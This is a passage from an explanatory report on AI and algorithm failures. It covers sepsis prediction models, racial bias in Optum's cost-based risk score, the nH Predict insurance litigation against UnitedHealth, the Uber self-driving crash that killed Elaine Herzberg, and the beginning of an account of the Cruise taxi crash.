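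The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan, after each had retrained the model and started using it. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Dutta and colleagues likewise found little or no drop when they removed predictions made after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but removing those made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 under the Sepsis-3 definition.

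Doctors' behaviour still affects who counts as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3 as these studies apply it, a patient has a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treats never counts as a missed case. An alarm could also make itself appear correct by prompting a doctor to place both orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that recorded sepsis rates stayed steady after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

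Most alarms are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed it within 12 hours. The threshold needed to reach 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get far more alarms than it expected. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, a limitation that excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

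Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that even these figures overstate the model's performance. Most studies use one score per patient, usually the highest. But patients without sepsis often go home within hours, so they have fewer chances to get a high score, and false alarms given to septic patients days before they fall ill may not be counted. At three hospitals near Boston, the revised model had an AUROC of 0.86 by this method. When the researchers judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

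That 0.62 is lower than other teams found when they scored individual predictions. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 over eight. One likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local retraining. They also averaged separate results for each hour of the stay.

The studies differ on what hospitals should do about the alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing them, for example for eight hours after a patient's first alert. They found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been correct.

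Many patients do not yet benefit from the improvement. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model, but more than 100 still used the original, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues.

### A failure in Berlin and a success from Duke

Sepsis models other than Epic's can also perform poorly at a new hospital. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues applied a neural network trained on American intensive-care records, without retraining, to 40,132 intensive-care admissions at Berlin's Charité hospital. Its AUROC was 0.84 on American patients held back for testing and 0.67 in Berlin. When the researchers scored a single prediction made six hours before sepsis onset, the Berlin AUROC was 0.61.

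The network's inputs included markers showing which measurements were missing. These can help with prediction because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, but testing habits differ between hospitals, so the markers may encode local practice, as Do and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the drop may also come from the labels. The Berlin records had no laboratory cultures, so the researchers inferred suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

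Sepsis Watch, a neural network developed at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, did much better than Epic's model when tested at another health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital group, and found that the AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025).

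The setting probably explains much of this. Most people in an emergency department have no sign of sepsis and are easy to rank as low risk, whereas nearly everyone in intensive care is seriously ill. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the revised Epic model had an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The original model also did better in an emergency department than on Michigan's inpatients, but its AUROC there was only 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the revised model. An easier setting alone therefore doesn't produce results like those at Summa.

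Duke's choice of target may have helped too. Its developers defined sepsis by signs of inflammation, evidence of organ failure and an order for a blood culture, rather than by billing codes. But that definition still depends on a doctor's suspicion, and the model's inputs, like Epic's, include medications. Without a test like Kamran and colleagues', it is hard to know how much of Sepsis Watch's accuracy comes from patients whom doctors had already started to treat. The Summa test was also not fully independent, because two of its authors, Sendak and Ratliff, had helped install the system at Duke.

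A model can have a high AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. Valan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all detection rates. It was between 0.177 and 0.252, similar to the 0.24 that Dutta and colleagues found for the revised Epic model, although the comparison is rough because the base rates differ.

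Duke put unusual effort into what happened after an alarm. A team from several professions designed the emergency department's procedure around the system, Sepsis Watch, which updated its risk scores every hour and checked every five minutes for patients who met the sepsis criteria. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review, reports that the system identified about 14 such patients a day and another 7 at high risk during its six-month pilot, and that it improved care. But the report on the pilot itself, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020), gives no data on whether patients did better.

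## Health algorithms that decided who received care

Epic's sepsis alarm advised staff who were already treating the patient. Predictions from two other American systems helped decide who would get care, and for how long. One was a risk score that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra help. It gave Black patients the same score as healthier white patients because it predicted spending instead of illness. The other, nH Predict, estimates how long someone will need nursing care after leaving hospital. Plaintiffs say UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used it to cut off payment. The company denies this, and as of late 2026 no court has decided who is right.

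### A risk score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses, easier appointments and help with medication. Places are limited, so hospitals buy software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm of this kind. An earlier conference version, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), gives the algorithm's reach as 70 million people in its full title.

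The program used a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict the next year's medical spending. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for extra help, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. They measured illness mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or kidney disease. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that the Black patients' illnesses were less well controlled.

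The score predicted cost accurately, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions. Patients who struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work use less care, and some doctors may also treat Black patients differently. A Black patient who cost as much as a white patient was therefore usually sicker. Hospitals cared about patients' need for care, but the score used cost as a proxy, which understated that need more for Black patients than for white patients.

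Suppose Anna, who is white, and Ruth, who is Black, each have four chronic conditions and need the same care. Anna sees her doctors regularly, and her care costs $3,000 per condition, or $12,000 a year. Ruth lives far from the clinic and misses appointments, so her care costs $2,400 per condition, or $9,600. A model that predicts both costs perfectly and selects patients above $10,000 would select Anna and reject Ruth. Ruth would need a fifth condition to reach Anna's $12,000. If the model predicted the number of conditions instead, the two women would score the same.

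Black patients should have made up a much larger share of those who qualified automatically for the programme, because they were sicker. A quick check of who got in would have missed this, because Black patients looked over-represented at 17.7% of that group and about 12% of the sample. To estimate how large their share should have been, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

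That simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient was, which a hospital choosing patients in advance can only predict. To see what a different target could achieve in practice, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data. When the target was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring group. Their share was 21.0% when the target was avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share without new information about patients. Chronic conditions are still an imperfect target, since someone who rarely sees a doctor gets fewer diagnoses.

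The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tried having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Press reports identified the program as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the program unless the company could show that the program did not discriminate. Optum replied that the cost prediction was only one of many pieces of information meant to guide the choice of patients, along with doctors' own knowledge. In 2022, California's attorney general asked 30 hospital chief executives which algorithms they used and what they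 did about racial bias.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

UnitedHealth also sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older Americans. These plans cover care after a hospital stay, for example in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The insurer can review a nursing facility stay while it is under way, and if it denies further coverage, the patient has to leave or start paying.

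naviHealth, the company that made nH Predict, began reviewing such stays for UnitedHealth in July 2019. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024. The insurance critic Wendell Potter writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the software compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

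Such an estimate could have a weakness similar to Impact Pro's. How long earlier patients stayed depended on how ill they were, but also on when their insurers stopped paying and whether relatives could look after them at home. A model that predicts past stays accurately could therefore still underestimate what a patient needs. It is unknown whether nH Predict does this.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that the company did not cover the services he received after the denial, but denies wrongdoing.

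### What the plaintiffs allege and what UnitedHealth answers

The plaintiffs sued in November 2023. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, overrode the patients' own physicians, and threatened to fire employees who departed from the software's estimates. They also allege that the company knew the tool was inaccurate, because patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. When a patient won, UnitedHealth allegedly sent another denial immediately, so the patient had to keep appealing or give up.

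Potter cites internal naviHealth documents, reported by the health news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Employees who missed the target risked discipline. If those documents are accurate, the estimate worked much like a limit, whatever its official status.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account, calling nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan ahead. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that the care is medically necessary, one of about 122 doctors reviews the patient's records and decides. The company's position has become clearer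 since the 2025 ruling, which records it as denying "any use of nH Predict". The 2026 brief describes coordinators using the tool but denies that it replaced doctors in coverage decisions.

Both accounts could be partly true. A doctor may sign every denial while the software's estimate determines which cases the doctor sees and what they expect to find. A doctor can also sign a denial without reading the file carefully. In a separate lawsuit over a system called PxDx, plaintiffs allege that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, at about one per second. The important evidence in the UnitedHealth case will therefore be how often its doctors departed from the software's estimate and what happened to employees who did.

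### What the court has ruled

UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because no plaintiff had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal, which the law normally requires before a lawsuit. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from that requirement. They alleged that the company issued new denials after each successful appeal and paid the few claims that got close to the final level. If so, almost nobody could finish the process. A judge has to assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that UnitedHealth did these things.

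Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on these plans. The two that survived allege breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal fairly under a contract. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had told members that its clinical staff and physicians "make decisions on the health care services you receive". The case now depends on whether the company kept that promise, rather than on whether nH Predict was accurate.

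In her March 2026 *Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, why the company developed it and whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations on care. But it can keep the tool's data, rules and source code, because Elkins did not consider them relevant to a contract dispute. The lawsuit may therefore reveal a great deal about how staff used the tool but very little about its accuracy.

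The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth took on naviHealth's staff and review procedures along with its software, so the increase does not show the effect of the software alone.

The plaintiffs want to represent everyone affected by the alleged practice. One measure of damages they propose is how much members overpaid for their insurance, because they paid for a review by clinicians that they allegedly did not get (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026)). UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that it had raised this defence too late, but Elkins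 allowed it on September 1, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

As of that month, the court had not certified a class, so it had not yet allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other members. Under a May 2026 schedule, the deadline for requesting certification is December 31, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Those dates may slip, because in September Elkins also gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

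### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The "90% error rate" that social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, where it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to Potter, the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Suppose UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials. On the complaint's figures, 200 patients appealed and 180 of them won. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800 denials. Based on the appeals alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unreviewed denial was correct, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong.

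Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, in which case the share of wrong denials is below 90%. But some people with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal or have no relative to help with the paperwork. A reversal also doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong, because the patient may have sent in new records or the insurer may have paid to end the dispute. And the share of wrong denials can differ from the share of wrong predictions, because a doctor may deny care for reasons unrelated to the prediction, and the denials leave out patients whose stays the insurer paid for in full.

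The 90% figure may not describe UnitedHealth. In its formal answer, the company says the figure appears to come from data on Medicare Advantage insurers in general. Potter reports that in 2023 these insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve care of all kinds. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers or outside reviewers reversed roughly one denial in ten.

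A random sample of denials would give a much better estimate, because it would include patients who never appealed. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of such a sample, drawn from one week of denials by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2019. Its reviewers concluded that 13% of the denied requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules, far below 80% but still a lot of people. The sample covered insurers in general, so it can't show how often nH Predict was wrong. A similar review of UnitedHealth's nursing-home denials could show this by comparing the software's estimate with each patient's records.

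### Rules for insurers and hospitals

The federal agency that runs Medicare issued a rule in April 2023 that applies to Medicare Advantage coverage from January 2024, too late for Lokken, who was denied coverage in 2022. Insurers must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and decide each case on the patient's own medical history, condition and doctors' recommendations. Under the agency's February 2024 guidance, an insurer may use a tool like nH Predict to help predict how long a patient will need care, but it may not end coverage on the prediction alone and must reassess the patient's condition first.

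The rule does not discourage insurers from reviewing care. UnitedHealth Group quotes the agency as saying in the same document that review tools are an important way to "reduce inappropriate utilization". In late 2024 the agency proposed further safeguards on insurers' use of AI but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

Some states have gone further. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, and has barred insurers from relying only on data about groups of patients. Arizona, Maryland and Texas have passed related laws. These laws protect people with many kinds of private insurance, but probably not those in Medicare Advantage. Federal law overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, except on licensing and solvency, which is also why most of the claims against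 UnitedHealth failed.

The main federal rule for hospitals is a 2024 anti-discrimination regulation, which also covers many insurers. It prohibits them from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about patients' care. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. That duty would cover a program like Impact Pro because it used age and sex. But a hospital would not discover the program's racial bias by reading the list of inputs, because race was not on it. The hospital would have to compare how ill Black and white patients with the same score were, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

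## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an autonomous vehicle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian and did not brake. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down towards her phone.

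Much more is known about this failure than about the medical ones. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated it for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's log, its cameras and the operator's phone records.

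### How the software predicted movement

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an *automated driving system*, software meant to do all the driving, at least under set conditions. Uber's system worked only on routes the company had mapped in advance. A laser scanner, eight radars and cameras detected objects around the car, and the software labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

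NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software then predicted where the object would go, based partly on a goal that came with the object's label. For example, the software normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The prediction also used the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it.

Whenever Uber's software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, which it needed to calculate speed and direction. Suppose a woman on foot is 20 feet from the car's lane and, a second later, 15 feet from it. From those two positions, the software could calculate that she is approaching at 5 feet per second and will reach the lane in three more seconds. If her label changes between the two sightings, the software has only the 15-foot position and can't calculate her speed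 or direction.

The software then had to rely on the object's goal, but some objects had none. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. It could identify a pedestrian elsewhere on the road, but to predict that they would cross, it had to track their movement while the label "pedestrian" stayed the same. Herzberg was about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, and the software kept changing her label.

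### From detection to impact

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was walking across its path from left to right.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
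| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, directly in its path |

Each time the software relabeled her, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing. When it kept a label long enough to predict any movement, it predicted that she would move along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do, but she was walking across it.

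At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her on the right. This could have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds, the plan was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

The car still did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called *action suppression*, for any emergency that required a very abrupt change in braking or braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the force of gravity. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. During the delay, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm alerted her to the emergency.

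After the delay, if braking as hard as Uber's limits allowed would prevent the collision entirely, the software would do so. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had already slowed a little, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

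Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and the car had only 1.2 seconds. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once within those limits would have delayed the car's arrival by about a tenth of a second. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police estimate that Herzberg needed to walk another 2.1 feet to get clear, which takes nearly half a second at an ordinary pace. The car had a better chance of avoiding her in the four seconds before the emergency, when a correct prediction would have allowed it to slow down normally.

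### Volvo's brakes

The XC90 came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. According to both companies, Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own warning and braking system active, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 versions, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

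The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which the system was designed to handle pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a closed track with a real XC90 and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either stopped in time or hit the dummy much more slowly. An ordinary XC90 would therefore probably have been safer for Herzberg, in this respect, than Uber's modified one.

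### What the operator was doing

Rafaela Vasquez, then 44, was alone in the car. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the drive. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the road where the crash later happened. She last looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about a second before it.

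She told investigators that she had been using the tablet Uber provided for reporting problems, but the tablet's records show no activity in the 19 minutes before the crash. She also told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Herzberg is visible in the car's video for only about two seconds, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it much easier to see there than the video suggests. A police officer driving the car slowly could see a stand-in with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

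That officer knew where to look, and the NTSB made a more cautious estimate because the car was coming out of a curve when its sensors first detected Herzberg. Even a careful driver might not have noticed her until the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact. Such a driver would still have had about two seconds to start braking and could have stopped in time.

It is hard to pay attention for that long. Decades of research on pilots, air traffic controllers and others who supervise machines have documented *automation complacency*, which means monitoring a system less carefully because it seldom fails. People become worse at noticing failures as the system becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Complacency is a reason not to make one person's attention the main safeguard, though it does not explain why she was streaming a show,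 which broke Uber's rules.

### How Uber ran its tests

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Then the company introduced the tablet, gave both jobs to one person and used the change to put more cars on the road. This left nobody else in the car to spot hazards or to notice if the operator was watching television.

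Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and in late 2017 she received an award for good performance.

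Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also acted as safety manager.

The division also knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. Yet Uber had not designed the software to account for them. Tempe differs in this way from the medical failures, where Google, for example, had not measured how its eye-screening software would perform with the dim rooms and slow connections in Thai clinics.

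Arizona did little to check any of this. Under a 2015 order from the governor, a company could test self-driving cars without applying for permission. A second order, issued less than three weeks before the crash, required a written statement about safety, but only for cars with nobody inside, so Uber never had to file one. California required a permit, operator training and reports of crashes. The federal government asked companies for voluntary safety self-assessments, but nobody evaluated them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had a permit to test in California.

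### The official cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the automated driving system", because her personal phone distracted her visually throughout the trip. It named three contributing failures at Uber's self-driving division:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
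- a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency

It described these as "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk also contributed, as did the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood strongly suggested that the drug had impaired her. She also crossed where signs prohibited it, although decorative brickwork on the median looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

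The statement of cause does not include the software's mistakes. The investigators expected an unfinished system to make mistakes, so they concentrated on whether Uber had enough safeguards for when it did. They separately found that Uber had increased the risk by barring its system from braking merely to soften a crash and by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

### Twenty-four sources of risk

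Macrae, a safety researcher at the University of Nottingham, used the crash to build a general list of what can go wrong in and around autonomous systems. He worked through 48 public documents: 18 from the NTSB, seven from Uber and its reviewers, and 23 from the press. He drew 24 patterns of risk from them, in five groups.

The technological group includes "hazard masking", in which a design feature hides a danger, as discarding the tracking history did. The structural group includes the "failure cascade", in which one error disables the next safeguard. In Tempe, the wrong labels prevented a correct prediction, so the system recognised the emergency too late for the permitted braking to prevent the crash. The organisational group includes problems such as the loss of the second operator. The epistemic group concerns a company's failure to learn from its own experience, such as Uber reportedly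 taking days to review near misses, including one in which a car drove on a sidewalk. The cultural group includes the pursuit of a publicly visible number that is a poor measure of safety, in this case miles driven.

Macrae mainly adds to the official account by linking these groups. Press reports said that Uber wanted to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018 and had set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Days later, according to the same reports, it disabled emergency braking in some situations. If so, Uber limited the car's braking partly to make rides smoother, and not only to avoid false alarms, the reason it gave investigators. A few days before the crash, a manager reportedly advised colleagues not to drive the cars more than necessary.

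Many of the cultural patterns rest on such reports, often from unnamed insiders, and the NTSB did not confirm them. A single crash can't show which of the 24 patterns mattered most, since companies whose test cars never killed anyone may have had many of the same problems. Macrae calls the framework provisional.

Few other AI failures are documented well enough for such a detailed list, since most AI incidents leave only news stories. In this case, the car had recorded its labels, predictions and plans several times a second, and Uber gave investigators a playback of them. The NTSB published 43 supporting documents along with its report, Uber published an internal and an external review of its safety practices, and employees talked to reporters.

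### Who took the blame

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports. Under the plea agreement, the offence becomes a misdemeanour if she completes the probation.

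According to the commentary site Visual Expert, Arizona assigned no blame to Uber, and some people thought the state was protecting its economy more than the public. The NTSB's findings did not settle the legal question because the agency does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

The case against Vasquez is that she had three weeks of training, knew that watching the road was her main task, and was streaming a show instead. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes a poster in Uber's garage that showed a driver staring at a phone, with the warning "It Can Wait". An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or at least made the impact less severe.

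Critics object that Vasquez alone faced punishment for a crash that Uber and Arizona had made more likely. Uber had designed the car to depend on her in an emergency, gave her almost no warning of one, removed her colleague and rarely checked on her. The NTSB found evidence that both Vasquez and Uber were negligent, but punishing Vasquez could do little to protect people from the other test cars. Uber ran 40 test cars in Tempe, with 254 operators, and only the company could change the software, staffing and monitoring for all of them.

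### What Uber and the regulators changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When the company resumed in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a 25 mph limit and put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager.

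After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision, and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. It had changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands took priority, so the technical conflict between the two systems was solvable within nine months.

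Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. That version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking in time to prevent the crash. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the software would handle other unusual encounters with pedestrians, because Uber's engineers had fixed this failure knowing what happened in Tempe.

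Regulators changed less. Pennsylvania officials, who said the crash had strongly influenced them, published guidance in July 2018. To get a state permit to test above 25 mph, companies needed either a second person in the car or extra training for a lone operator. The permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state obtained one. The driverless taxis that came later carry no operator, so these precautions don't apply to them.

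The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot impose them. It asked federal regulators to make the safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them, and it asked Arizona to require an expert-reviewed application before any test. When the NTSB published its report in November 2019, Arizona had not added this requirement, and any company other than Uber could still test there as Uber had.

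## Driverless taxis from Cruise and Waymo

By 2023, Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, were running driverless taxis in San Francisco. That October, a car hit a woman there, and a Cruise taxi then ran over her, stopped, and dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise did not tell its state and federal regulators about the dragging, and it lost its California permit three weeks later. Waymo's taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026, even after a software fix, but they crash far less often per mile than human drivers do.

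### Seventeen seconds in San Francisco

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to assume that they show Cruise in the best possible light. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

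At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, the taxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan. The light turned green and both cars were accelerating when a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. During the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it reached her. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

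Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The taxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider a collision possible. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver fled. About a second later, the taxi's software lost track of her, although it still recognised her intermittently.

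The impact threw her into the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the taxi, which reached her 0.78 seconds later. According to Exponent, the taxi would have missed her if it had started braking at once. It sent the braking command half a second later, when it detected an unidentified obstacle. It hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. The taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact and started moving again a twentieth of a second later.

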